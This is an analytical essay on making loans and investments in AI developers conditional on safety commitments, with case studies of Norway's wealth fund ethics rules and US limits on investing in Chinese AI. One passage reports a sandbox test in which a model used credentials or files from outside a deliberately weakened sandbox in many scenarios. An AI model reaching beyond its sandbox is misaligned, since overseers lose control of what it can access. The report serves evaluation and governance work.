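# Conditioning financing and investment in AI developers on safety commitments

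## How financiers attach conditions to money

Conditional finance means lending to a company, or buying a stake in it, only on terms that govern what the company does. Banks make borrowers promise to publish accounts and keep their debts below a ceiling, and some pension funds refuse to own tobacco companies or the makers of certain weapons. Financiers could use the same tools in AI. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs a great deal of outside money for chips and data centres, and its lenders and investors could ask for safety commitments in return. Those who finance a deployer, meaning a company or public body that uses an AI system in its own products or operations, could do the same.

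Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list investors' checks on companies among four market mechanisms that could govern AI, next to insurance, auditing and procurement. Control over money, they argue, comes with its own means of enforcement: a lender can stop paying without asking a regulator. They do not think markets alone would protect the public, and their own formula for the value of a risky investment helps to explain why:

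*RAV* = *E(X)* − *λ* · *σ(X)*

Here *RAV* is the risk-adjusted value, *E(X)* the expected return, *σ(X)* the standard deviation of that return (how widely it could swing) and *λ* the investor's dislike of risk. If the expected return is $20 million, the standard deviation is $30 million and *λ* is 0.5, the investment is worth 20 − 0.5 × 30 = $5 million, so the investor goes ahead. If the company's product also does $50 million of damage to strangers who can never recover it from the company, the value is still $5 million, because *E(X)* counts only the investor's private returns. A safety condition is one way to bring that damage into the investor's decision.

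### Who supplies the money, and when they can refuse it

A venture investor buys new shares in a private company, usually over several rounds, and can refuse to invest at each one. Before paying, the investor can ask for a board seat, regular information and protective provisions, which are vetoes over listed decisions such as a sale of the company. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a note on venture terms by the law firm Goodwin, reports that investor-friendly provisions are still normal across most of the market, but that in a small part of it investors compete so hard that founders can insist on their own terms. The leading AI developers are presumably in that part, so they might well decline to give investors a safety veto.

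Stock-market funds mostly buy shares from other shareholders, so a fund that refuses to buy takes no cash out of the company. At most, its refusal lowers the share price a little and makes the company's next issue of new shares more expensive, and how much that matters is an empirical question. Funds that track an index cannot refuse, since they hold whatever the index holds, but they can vote at shareholder meetings and have access to management. Funds have more influence when a private company first sells shares to the public, because the company has to disclose how it governs itself and large funds can stay away unless the terms improve.

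A bank or private lender gets no vote, but it writes the most detailed contract. It can refuse to sign, hold back later instalments, or refuse to refinance when an old loan falls due and the company has to borrow again to repay it.

Two kinds of public financier also lend. A development bank belongs to one or more governments and lends for public purposes such as infrastructure or new industries, so it can refuse a loan for policy reasons as well as credit reasons. An export credit agency is a state body that offers loans, guarantees or insurance to help foreign buyers pay for its country's exports. The buyer is often the borrower, so the conditions would tend to apply directly to a foreign deployer or data-centre operator and only indirectly to the developer that sold the system.

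It is unclear how much these conditions affect developers' decisions. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 forum post, suggests that investors' power varies by company, type of decision and timescale, and that some developers may have largely escaped it. One reader replied that informal power deserves more attention, and pointed to the 2023 crisis at OpenAI. As the reader understood it, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had no formal control over the company but could credibly threaten to hire away its staff.

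### Screening, engagement and the parts of a loan

Screening means checking a company against set criteria before or after investing in it. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network of large investors, agreed with two other industry bodies to define it as "applying rules based on defined criteria that determine whether an investment is permissible." For example, a fund could check every AI developer it owns once a year for a published safety policy and sell those without one. Under the PRI's guidance, deciding case by case is not screening, because it doesn't apply a fixed rule.

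The rule can set an absolute standard or one relative to other companies. The choice matters a lot for safety, because a fund that keeps only the better half of AI developers will keep that half however badly they all behave.

An exclusion list is a list of products, activities or named companies that a financier will not fund. For example, a development bank might put fully autonomous weapons on its list and turn away every applicant that makes them.

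Engagement means pressing a company to change while keeping the shares. A pension fund with one per cent of a developer might write to the chair, meet the directors and vote against them each year until the company publishes its test results. The PRI uses "stewardship" only for influence that protects clients' overall long-term value, including the economic and social assets that all their investments depend on. A widely invested fund has a financial reason to care about harm a developer does to others, because it probably owns shares in the companies harmed.

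Loans offer most of the precise tools for attaching conditions to money. CGAP's *Commercial Loan Agreements* (2006), a guide for microfinance institutions that borrow from banks, explains an ordinary loan contract clause by clause. Negotiation usually starts with a term sheet, a short summary of the main terms. The lender's credit committee often approves the loan based on this summary, so either side will struggle to add a safety term afterwards.

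Lenders can also set conditions precedent, which must be met before they pay out. For example, a lender might release the second instalment of a data centre loan only after an outside laboratory has tested the developer's newest model. The LSTA, a trade association for the loan market, separates conditions that apply once, at closing, from "ongoing conditions" that apply at every borrowing. Ongoing conditions are far more useful for AI models, which change within months.

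A covenant is a borrower's binding promise to do something, or not to do something, while the debt is outstanding. For example, an AI developer might promise to tell the lender of any serious security breach within three days. Lenders commonly also obtain the right to inspect the borrower's property and records, which would be useful if the covenant concerned safety tests.

An event of default is a breach of contract that lets the lender demand early repayment or take the collateral. For example, if the developer concealed a security breach, the lender could demand the whole loan back at once. Lenders seldom hope to use these clauses. CGAP describes the usual aim as getting the borrower to negotiate early, and a borrower who needs a waiver may have to offer a fee or a concession in return. Many loan contracts also contain a cross-default clause, under which a default on one loan counts as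 a default on another, so one lender's demand can trigger repayment demands on all of a company's debts. A lender is unlikely to risk that over a late test report, but it might well hold back an instalment.

### What a usable criterion contains

A financier can enforce a criterion only if the wording settles who is covered, what is tested, what evidence counts and what happens if the test is failed. Ordinary finance has good models, such as the law firm Sidley's sample wording for a loan to an AI company, under which the loan may never exceed 80% of the collateral's market value, according to the latest valuation. The borrower is covered, the ratio is the test and the valuation is the evidence, so the parties don't have to argue about what "too much debt" means. Elsewhere in the contract, a breach would count as an event of default.

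The PRI recommends that fund managers disclose, for each screen, the characteristic they look at, the threshold, and whether crossing it puts a company in or out. The list doesn't include the evidence used to judge a company, and the closest item is a reference to any outside law or standard behind the rule. Evidence is probably the hardest part of a condition on AI safety. Professional valuers can price a building or a rack of chips, but no equally established profession certifies that a model is safe. A contract might accept the developer's own statement, a published document, an outside tester's report or an inspection by the lender, in rising order of cost.

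CGAP advises borrowers to qualify their statements where they can with phrases such as "to the best of the borrower's knowledge". That phrase would seriously weaken a safety clause, because a developer that never tested its model could truthfully say it knew of no danger. CGAP also warns borrowers against requirements that documents be "satisfactory in form and substance" to the lender, since a lender that no longer wants the deal could use the phrase to back out. A developer would have the same objection to a clause requiring "satisfactory safety".

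Deciding which companies the conditions cover needs as much care, because a borrower could otherwise move its riskiest work to a sister company. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with part of this problem. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), its heavier duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

### One worry, written five ways

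One fear is that an AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. This is a dual-use problem, meaning that the same technology has both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and helps the software's owners fix them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) made this point about a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

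A financier could write the fear down in at least five ways. The wordings below are illustrations and come from no actual contract.

| Kind of rule | Who is covered and what is tested | Evidence | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product criterion (what a company makes) | No company in the fund may sell a product able to find and exploit software flaws unaided | Capability tests | The fund sells its shares |
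| Conduct criterion (how a company behaves) | No company in the fund may release a model that its own tests found dangerous before adding safeguards | Test records, incident reports | Engagement, then sale |
| End-use test (what a product is for) | The borrower shall not supply models for breaking into systems without the owner's permission | Customer checks, usage logs | Event of default after 30 days to put it right |
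| Compute threshold (calculations used in training) | The borrower shall train no model with more than 10^26 operations without the lender's consent | Chip records, cloud bills | Lender withholds the next instalment |
| Process requirement (procedures a company must keep) | The borrower shall keep a safety framework covering cyberattacks and test every model against it before release | The framework, test reports | Lender withholds the next instalment |

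The product criterion would catch firms that sell hacking tools, but also the leading general-purpose developers and the people who use their models for defence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, and that Mozilla has spent the year using Claude models to harden its Firefox browser. A fund could soften the rule with a revenue threshold, as in the PRI's example of excluding companies that earn 10% or more from tobacco. General-purpose developers would then pass, because their accounts don't list revenue from cyberattacks. The drafter would still have to define the product. Fable and Mythos both fail if the product is the underlying model, while only Mythos, the version meant for defenders, fails if it is the service.

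A conduct criterion can distinguish a careful developer from a careless one even when their models are equally capable, which seems to me its main advantage over a rule about products.

 

Screening also relies on past conduct. The fund learns of a careless release only after it happens, and often only if someone discloses the company's internal tests. A clean record is weak evidence about the next model, and models change quickly. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, across more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5, released in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%.

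The end-use test depends on permission, which separates a crime from a penetration test, an attack that a company authorises on its own systems. Anthropic's verification programmes for Mythos already work a little like this. The test is hard to enforce because users lie, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can no longer see who uses them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already run, but they were rated ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty was rated adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

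A compute threshold costs the least to verify, and a lender can write it into a contract before the model exists. But it does not measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it catches a huge model that is bad at them and misses a small one built for the purpose. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design but might take only 10^24 in another that compensates by running the model many times on each problem. The second model would reach only one per cent of a 10^26 threshold. Ansari still regards thresholds as a useful first filter, and a lender could use one to decide which borrowers need the expensive checks.

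The process requirement depends on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks typically set capability thresholds, describe how the company will protect the model from theft and misuse, state when it will halt a release or stop development, and provide for testing, oversight and revision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the central mechanism "if-then commitments", under which a company takes a given step if a test shows that a model has reached a given capability.

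Developers' thresholds for cyberattack capability vary a good deal. METR quotes Amazon's threshold as a model that would let someone with undergraduate-level knowledge find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, described its threshold as cutting an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined set no fixed threshold and listed the capability as one to investigate, partly because similar skills might help with defence.

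A developer with no safety plan would breach a covenant to "keep a safety framework", but a developer that follows a weak plan would not. The developer can also rewrite the plan after the lender has paid. SB 53 permits this, though a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define that term, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A lender can protect itself better by naming the dated version of the framework in the contract and requiring its own consent to any change that weakens it. It would then need someone who can judge which changes weaken the framework.

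## Norway's wealth fund: autonomous weapons, surveillance and the largest technology companies

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas income abroad. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2.3 trillion. Its written ethical rules, in place since 2004, cover weapons, human rights, corruption and the environment, and were not written with AI safety in mind. AI has come up under them anyway, first as a possible weapon and later as a service from companies so large that the Norwegian government did not want to risk losing them from the portfolio.

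### How the rules worked

Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund for the Ministry of Finance. The fund stays close to a broad index of 70% shares and 30% bonds, and owns on average about 1.5% of nearly 8,500 companies. These figures come from *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), the government's mandate for a committee reviewing the rules. When the bank excludes a company, the company also drops out of the fund's reference index, so missing its gains doesn't count against the managers.

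The fund has two ethical obligations, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines* (2026). It must create lasting value for current and future generations of Norwegians, and it must avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. The exclusion rules serve the second obligation.

Some of those rules are product criteria, which exclude makers of tobacco, recreational cannabis and certain weapons, along with companies that depend heavily on coal. The coal rule originally covered companies with at least 30% of their business in coal, which left out very large, diversified companies. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* explains that the rule has also had an absolute threshold since 2019, so a large enough coal operation can lead to exclusion even if it is a small share of the company. By the end of 2025 the bank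 had excluded 65 companies over coal, more than under any other criterion.

The conduct criteria cover human rights violations, abuses in war, corruption, severe environmental damage and other gross breaches of ethical norms. The test is whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to or is responsible for such a breach. This requires much less than proof, and it covers possible future breaches as well as past ones.

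The Council on Ethics, an independent body that the ministry appoints, looked for companies that met the criteria and recommended either exclusion or observation, a kind of formal probation. Norges Bank's executive board made the decision, but first had to consider whether engaging with the company would work better. The board usually followed the Council's recommendation, according to a Reuters report published by MyJoyOnline, *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. After the fund had sold its shares, the Council published its full reasoning, often based on months or years of investigation.

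Publishing the Council's reasoning probably mattered more than selling the shares. A shareholder with 1.5% does little damage by leaving, but other investors could read the reasoning for free and act on it. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* describes the guidelines and the Council's work as a guide for hundreds of other investors. By November 2025 the list held 180 companies, equal to about 2% of the number in the portfolio.

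### Defining an autonomous weapon

In 2019 the government asked a committee under Professor Ola Mestad to review the rules. Mestad, Andresen and colleagues (2020), in *Verdier og ansvar* ("Values and responsibility"), unanimously proposed several changes, including adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list of excluded products.

The weapons list is based on the principle that the fund should not own companies that make weapons which, in normal use, violate fundamental humanitarian principles. The Mestad committee considered this principle technology-neutral, so a new weapon that fitted the description belonged on the list. Røde Kors' *Presiseringer og svar etter møte med Gjedrem-utvalget 7. august* (2026), a letter from the Norwegian Red Cross to the next review committee, reproduces the passage. The Mestad committee particularly worried that no human directly controls an autonomous weapon's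 decision to use force, which makes it unclear who is responsible. Dagsavisen's *Utvalg foreslår nytt kriterium om våpensalg for oljefondet* quoted this concern at the time.

Press reports described the proposal's scope imprecisely. Dagsavisen gave drones as an example of the weapons it covered, while E24's *Utvalg foreslår flere grep* called them partly self-governing weapons. But soldiers steer many drones remotely, and "partly self-governing" could describe a homing missile.

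In April 2021 the government accepted most of the committee's proposals but not the one on autonomous weapons. It agreed that the weapons were fundamentally problematic. However, the Ministry of Finance wrote in *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021) that there was "no clear definition" of them yet, and according to the committee nobody had used them yet. The ministry promised to keep examining the question while international work on guidelines continued.

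These two reasons are hard to reconcile, because without a definition nobody can say whether the weapons are in use. Navies have for decades had guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles once the crew switches them on, so under a loose definition autonomous weapons were already in service in 2021. Under a strict definition, which requires the weapon to hunt for human targets with nobody supervising, there were perhaps none. An exclusion list that adds a weapon only after armies have adopted it will also do nothing about the years in which companies develop it, when investors' money presumably matters most.

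Still, the demand for a definition was reasonable, and two other decisions in the same package suggest what the ministry was looking for. It added cannabis producers, citing Norway's ban on production and the international drug conventions it had ratified, so the drafters could rely on existing law. It also extended the nuclear weapons criterion to delivery platforms, but only to those "produced exclusively" for nuclear weapons, which covers a submarine that can carry only nuclear missiles but not an aircraft with other uses. For autonomous weapons, there was no treaty definition to borrow, and "exclusively" would not have helped much, because the software a drone uses to recognise vehicles is very similar to the software a car uses to avoid them.

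The question came up again in parliamentary papers in 2022 and 2024, but the list did not change. In January 2026 a group of Norwegian church and Quaker organisations asked the new committee to add AI-guided lethal weapons to it. Their submission, *Innspill til utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond* (Kvekerhjelp and KFUK-KFUM, 2026), argues that the war in Gaza has supplied the experience that was missing in 2021. It gives the example of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify targets.

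Lavender is a good test of any definition of "autonomous weapon". Selecting a person as a target and firing at that person are separate steps, and a human may review the selection before anyone fires, attentively or not. If the term means a machine that does both, it excludes a system that only produces names. If it means any system that selects targets, it covers data analysis software that doesn't control a weapon, and the maker could be a software company with thousands of civilian customers.

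The Red Cross offers the most usable wording so far. It would exclude makers of "autonomous weapons developed to operate without meaningful human control" and makers of autonomous weapons designed to be used against people. The rule would apply mainly to the company that builds the finished weapon, but also to suppliers of the software that identifies and selects targets and makes the final decision to use force. Most suppliers of chips, cloud computing or general-purpose models would therefore avoid exclusion unless they supplied those functions.

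The first half of this wording has a basis in Norwegian policy. The committee that designed the original rules in 2003 thought exclusions should start from products that Norway had clearly rejected and was working to restrict internationally. In 2024 Norway told the UN that international humanitarian law already prohibits autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Røde Kors acknowledges that the second half lacks this basis, because the Norwegian authorities have not called for a ban on the weapons it covers.

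"Meaningful human control" is a better term than "autonomous" because it describes what people fear losing, but it is much harder to check from outside. Control depends on how an army operates a weapon, how long the operator has to decide and how the software is configured, which an update can change after delivery. The word "developed" helps by shifting the focus to the maker's intent, but few arms companies will advertise that their product removes human control. The Council would have to rely on technical documents that it has no power to demand.

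International law may eventually define autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. An agreed definition is therefore unlikely before late 2028, more than eight years after the Mestad committee proposed the criterion.

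### Surveillance technology and the conduct route

The Mestad committee told the Council and the bank to pay particular attention to surveillance technology under the existing rules, and proposed no new product criterion for it. Mestad said most of the criteria were worded so that they could be applied to new problems.

In 2022, on the Council's advice, Norges Bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, under the human rights criterion. The Council saw an unacceptable risk that the company was contributing to serious human rights violations, given the record of the governments said to be among its customers. The Council had to establish who was buying, what those buyers did to people and whether the company's products could plausibly help them do it, but it did not have to define surveillance software or decide which features make it dangerous.

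The conduct criterion dealt with a dual-use technology that would have been very hard to put on a product list, because police forces use the same kinds of tools against ordinary crime. A financier worried about AI-enabled surveillance could copy this approach with few changes.

This approach is costly because somebody has to investigate each company, and much of the evidence comes from journalists and human rights groups. Like any screening on past conduct, it acts only after the conduct has occurred. Cognyte was also a small, specialised company, so leaving it out of a portfolio of thousands cost the fund practically nothing.

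The 2021 package added a related rule against companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violation of the laws of war, so a company's eligibility depends partly on how its buyers use the weapons.

### The suspension of November 2025

In 2025 the fund came under heavy pressure at home over its investments in Israel. That summer it exited about half of its Israeli holdings and sold its entire stake in Caterpillar, the American machinery company whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. The US government objected publicly.

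The Council then planned to look at technology companies. The UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese had reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the owner of Google, gave almost all of the Israeli government access to their cloud and AI services. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament in October that the existing rules were creating difficulties for the fund. On 4 November parliament voted to suspend the Council's recommendations and order a review.

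Stoltenberg was open about the reason. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) quotes the minister as saying that an independent body might decide to withdraw from "some of the largest companies in the world", which would undermine a broad, diversified index fund. At that point the Council had made no recommendation about the three companies, so the government was acting on a possibility. The government also denied that fear of upsetting Washington had played a part, but this is not entirely convincing, since Stoltenberg had mentioned the American complaints when explaining the decision.

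Much of the worry comes from how much of the fund is invested in a few companies. The seven largest US technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares in November 2025. If shares are about 70% of the fund, that is roughly a tenth of everything it owns, or over $200 billion. By October 2026, ten companies accounted for more than 20% of the share portfolio, according to MyJoyOnline. The fund also pays for about a quarter of Norway's public spending. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* ("More business, less ethics?"), published on the Norwegian broadcaster's site, Tollersrud (2026) asked whether the country could still afford its high ethical standards.

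According to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, Norges Bank calculated that excluding Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have reduced the fund's returns between 2012 and 2025 by 533 billion kroner. That is about 2.5% of the fund's value in November 2025, which IPE, a news service for pension investors, gave as 21 trillion kroner. The loss would have been large, but it does not look like a threat to the welfare state.

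The estimate is a limited guide to the future because it covers years in which these four companies did extraordinarily well. Excluding them would raise the fund's returns in a period when they lagged behind the market. The estimate also does not put a value on risk. Without the largest companies in the index, the fund's returns would differ more from the market's in both directions, and a finance minister might reasonably dislike that even if the exclusion cost nothing on average.

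Large companies are therefore harder for an investor to exclude. Leaving a company out costs more the greater its weight in the index, even if its conduct is no more serious than a smaller company's. Arild Hermstad, the leader of Norway's Greens, said of the suspension, "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want." The problem is especially serious for AI, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are among the largest companies, develop frontier models, host them or do both.

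The government raised a separate objection in its mandate for the review, noting that large technology companies supply both programs that most people use every day and products that go into weapons systems. It asked the committee to distinguish more clearly between goods developed for a particular use and goods with many uses, some of them military. The distinction is sensible because selling a cloud service open to any customer is weaker evidence about a company's conduct than building a system to order for an army. Cognyte's products were much closer to the made-to-order system.

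The government also asked whether the share of a company's business linked to a breach should count. That would work like a revenue test and favour the largest technology companies, because almost any activity is a small share of Microsoft's business. The church and Quaker groups objected that a violation is no less serious because a large company also does many other things. The fund's coal rule had already addressed this problem by adding an absolute threshold to the percentage. Nobody seems to have worked out an equivalent for military AI services, but a limit on the value of a contract, or on the computing power supplied under it, might be possible.

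### What engagement on AI consists of

The temporary rules kept every criterion. According to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the Council still looks for companies that breach the guidelines, but it only passes its findings to Norges Bank. The bank then talks to the companies, votes at their meetings and may sell within its ordinary mandate. The fund made no ethical divestments in the first eleven months. The bank has long been able to sell for financial reasons when a company falls short of its expectations, but it has used that power for relatively small investments, so selling on these grounds also poses little risk to the largest companies.

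In 2023 the bank published a view on responsible AI, which gave it a basis for engaging with companies on the subject. The bank holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It also wants companies to be transparent, to be able to explain how their systems work, and to manage the risks properly, including through human oversight.

These requests are reasonable, and the bank can put them to thousands of companies at once, deployers as well as developers. But they are weak criteria, because the view doesn't set a level at which a company fails or specify what evidence would show that it has. A developer with a thin safety framework could probably satisfy the view if it handled investor relations well. A financier could demand more by asking for specific things, such as published results of dangerous-capability tests, and voting against directors who refused. At Alphabet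 and Meta, the founders control most of the votes, which limits what outside shareholders could achieve even if they all voted together.

The bank also uses language models to screen new holdings, which partly addresses a problem the Mestad committee struggled with. The committee considered filtering out companies in advance in countries where the Council could find little information, but it decided that country and industry indices were too crude for this and preferred that the Council keep judging companies one by one. Language models can cheaply read local news and court reports in many languages, which makes it more realistic to judge thousands of companies individually. However, they cannot find information that nobody has reported, such as a developer's unpublished test results.

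### The Gjedrem committee's proposals

The review committee, chaired by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. It would make engagement the general rule. As NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the report, Norges Bank should first try to influence a company through active ownership when the Council finds a risk of serious breaches, and exclusion should remain available if that fails. The Council would still assess the risk, but would no longer recommend what to do about it. (NHH is the Norwegian School of Economics, where one of the nine committee members is a professor.)

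The committee also wants to let the fund buy shares in nuclear-weapons makers based in recognised nuclear-weapon states allied with Norway. Fourteen companies are on the exclusion list today because of nuclear weapons, among them Boeing, Airbus and Lockheed Martin. The committee would also remove the test of whether buyers use a company's weapons lawfully, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. If parliament agrees, the fund will lose the criterion closest to an end-use test five or six years after adopting it.

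Asharq Al-Awsat's *النرويج قد تسمح لصندوقها السيادي بالاستثمار في شركات تصنّع أسلحة نووية* reported that the committee would leave the other exclusion criteria, such as those on landmines, cluster bombs and coal, unchanged. Autonomous weapons would therefore presumably not be added to the criteria, despite requests from the Red Cross and the churches.

Gjedrem's main argument is that the fund's size has made it more visible abroad and therefore more politically vulnerable, as cash.ch's *Norwegen erwägt Ende des Investment-Banns für Rüstungskonzerne* reported. The committee also warned that foreign governments may increasingly see ethical exclusions as decisions of the Norwegian state and retaliate, according to Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari, ar putea*. The Caterpillar affair gives grounds for this concern.

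The chair of the Council on Ethics, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who also sat on the Mestad committee, shares this concern but reaches the opposite conclusion. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) describes an article in which he argued that the old arrangement had taken the politics out of exclusion. The Council applied fixed criteria consistently and predictably, and its reasons were public. Brandtzæg will resign if the government adopts the proposals, because he refuses to lead an advisory group "without any power".

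Brandtzæg seems to be right here. An independent council applying published criteria lets a government tell an angry ally that nobody in the cabinet chose the company. A central bank that is free to choose between quiet talks and a public sale will find that harder to say, because every sale will look like a decision it could have avoided. The formal powers have changed less than the uproar suggests, as the committee's defenders could point out, since Norges Bank always had the last word and always had to consider engagement first. But under the old rules the bank knew that the Council's recommendation would be published, which discouraged it from overruling the Council, and the new arrangement removes that deterrent.

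NHH says that the committee wants the reasons for exclusions to remain public, while a Reuters report on cash.ch says that the central bank would decide whether to publish them. Both can be correct, in which case publication would depend on the bank's goodwill. The published reasons would not cover companies that the bank decided to keep, which under an engagement-first rule would almost certainly include the largest AI companies.

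Among other critics, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch warned that the changes could make it harder to hold companies to account, and the Red Cross said that investing in nuclear weapons signals to the world that they are acceptable. In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), published in an engineering weekly, Schjerva (2026) argued that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other big technology companies could in practice be largely shielded from divestment.

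The proposals are now out for consultation. Norges Bank is due to give its opinion in January, the Ministry of Finance plans to present a new framework in spring 2027, and parliament should vote around the middle of that year. Observers regard approval as certain, according to cash.ch. The UN experts will still have more than a year of drafting left at that point, so if parliament wants to address autonomous weapons, it will have to write the definition itself.

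## US limits on investment in Chinese AI: from compute thresholds to a general ban

Since 2 January 2025, Americans who want to buy a stake in a private Chinese AI company have had to find out how much computing power it used to train its models and what it intends them for. The US Treasury Department used numerical thresholds to deal with the difficulty of defining AI. Norway's finance ministry had raised a similar problem in 2021, when it declined to exclude autonomous weapons because they had no clear definition. The US rule seems to be the most precise AI investment rule in force.

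The rule aims to protect US national security by keeping American money and expertise from helping China improve its weapons, spying and cyberattacks. A model's safety does not affect how the rule applies, so a Chinese developer that tests its models carefully is treated the same as one that tests nothing, if their models have the same size and uses. The rule is still relevant to drafting safety conditions because it makes a compute threshold and an end-use test legally enforceable. In October 2026, less than two years after the rule took effect, the Treasury proposed dropping both.

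### Who must comply, and which deals count

The rule, Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, carries out an executive order of August 2023. It covers US investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) contains the full text of the rule and the reasons for it.

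The duties fall on "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the country. An American parent company must also report its foreign subsidiaries' deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American, but can stay out of the decision and let colleagues make it. A lender could adapt these provisions to stop a borrower from moving risky work to an affiliate.

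The rule covers investment in companies that carry out a listed activity and are either Chinese or at least half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. It also covers investment in a holding company that gets more than half of its revenue or profit from such businesses, or spends more than half of its money through them.

Part 850 covers most ways of taking a stake, including buying shares, buying notes that convert into shares, forming a joint venture and building a new facility in China. It covers loans only if they give the lender something like ownership, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors. The 2024 draft would also have covered any loan that let the lender "make management decisions". Commenters asked whether ordinary covenants would do that, and the Treasury Department replaced the phrase with a test of whether the rights are typical of a loan. An American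 bank can therefore make an ordinary loan to a Chinese developer of surveillance software without breaching Part 850, though other US sanctions may prohibit the loan.

The Treasury's explanation is that American investors bring prestige, management advice and introductions to talent and other investors as well as money, while a bank that only collects interest brings little of this. That makes sense for a young software company, but it is less convincing for a company that trains large models, which needs a great deal of cash for chips and can buy them just as well with borrowed money.

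### The three tiers

Part 850 sorts investments in AI developers into tiers by intended use and training compute. A company falls into a tier if it meets either test.

| Tier | Use | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, if the developer designs the system exclusively for that use or intends it for that use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the system is trained primarily on biological sequence data |
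| Notifiable (the investor may go ahead but must tell the Treasury within 30 days of closing) | Designed to be used for the same purposes, but without meeting the stricter test above; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10^23 operations |
| Outside the programme | Any other use | 10^23 operations or fewer |

A company's presence on certain government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, moves it from notifiable to prohibited.

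A system "designed to be used" by a military is hard to distinguish from one "intended" for a military. The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies that do business with China, asked the Treasury to clarify "intended use" and "exclusive use", give specific examples and publish "fact-based technical criteria". The final rule includes more examples, including weapons targeting, combat simulation, location tracking and hidden listening devices, but it still depends on intent.

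The compute thresholds reflect the AI market in late 2024, and nobody had shown that models became dangerous at either level. The Treasury Department had offered three options for each tier, and several commenters wanted the highest for the prohibited tier, 10^26, which matched President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Treasury instead looked at how many models exceeded each level and where they came from. It chose 10^25 partly because that threshold covered some existing Chinese models, and it based the lower threshold, 10^23, on the number of known Chinese models it would cover.

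The lower threshold for biological data has a better technical basis. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences tend to be much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. One commenter argued that the link between compute and biological risk was inconclusive and that notification would be enough, but the Treasury kept the prohibition.

Investors also asked for a list of banned companies that their software could check automatically. The Treasury refused, because the list would change often and leave companies out. It also turned down a licensing system, which would have taken too much staff time. Investors therefore have to classify each company themselves.

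### One model under the rule

An American venture fund can invest in a private Chinese start-up that trains a chatbot with 3 × 10^24 operations and sells it to offices and schools, as long as the fund files a notice. The training compute is 30 times the notification threshold but 30% of the prohibition threshold, and none of the listed uses applies.

The start-up then offers the same model to a police force that wants to track faces and phones across a city. Because the developer now intends the model for mass surveillance, a new American investment would be illegal. If the police only wanted help recovering files from a suspect's phone, the use would be digital forensics and the investment would stay notifiable. If the developer had used the same amount of compute to train a model on genetic sequences, the investment would be illegal whoever the customers were.

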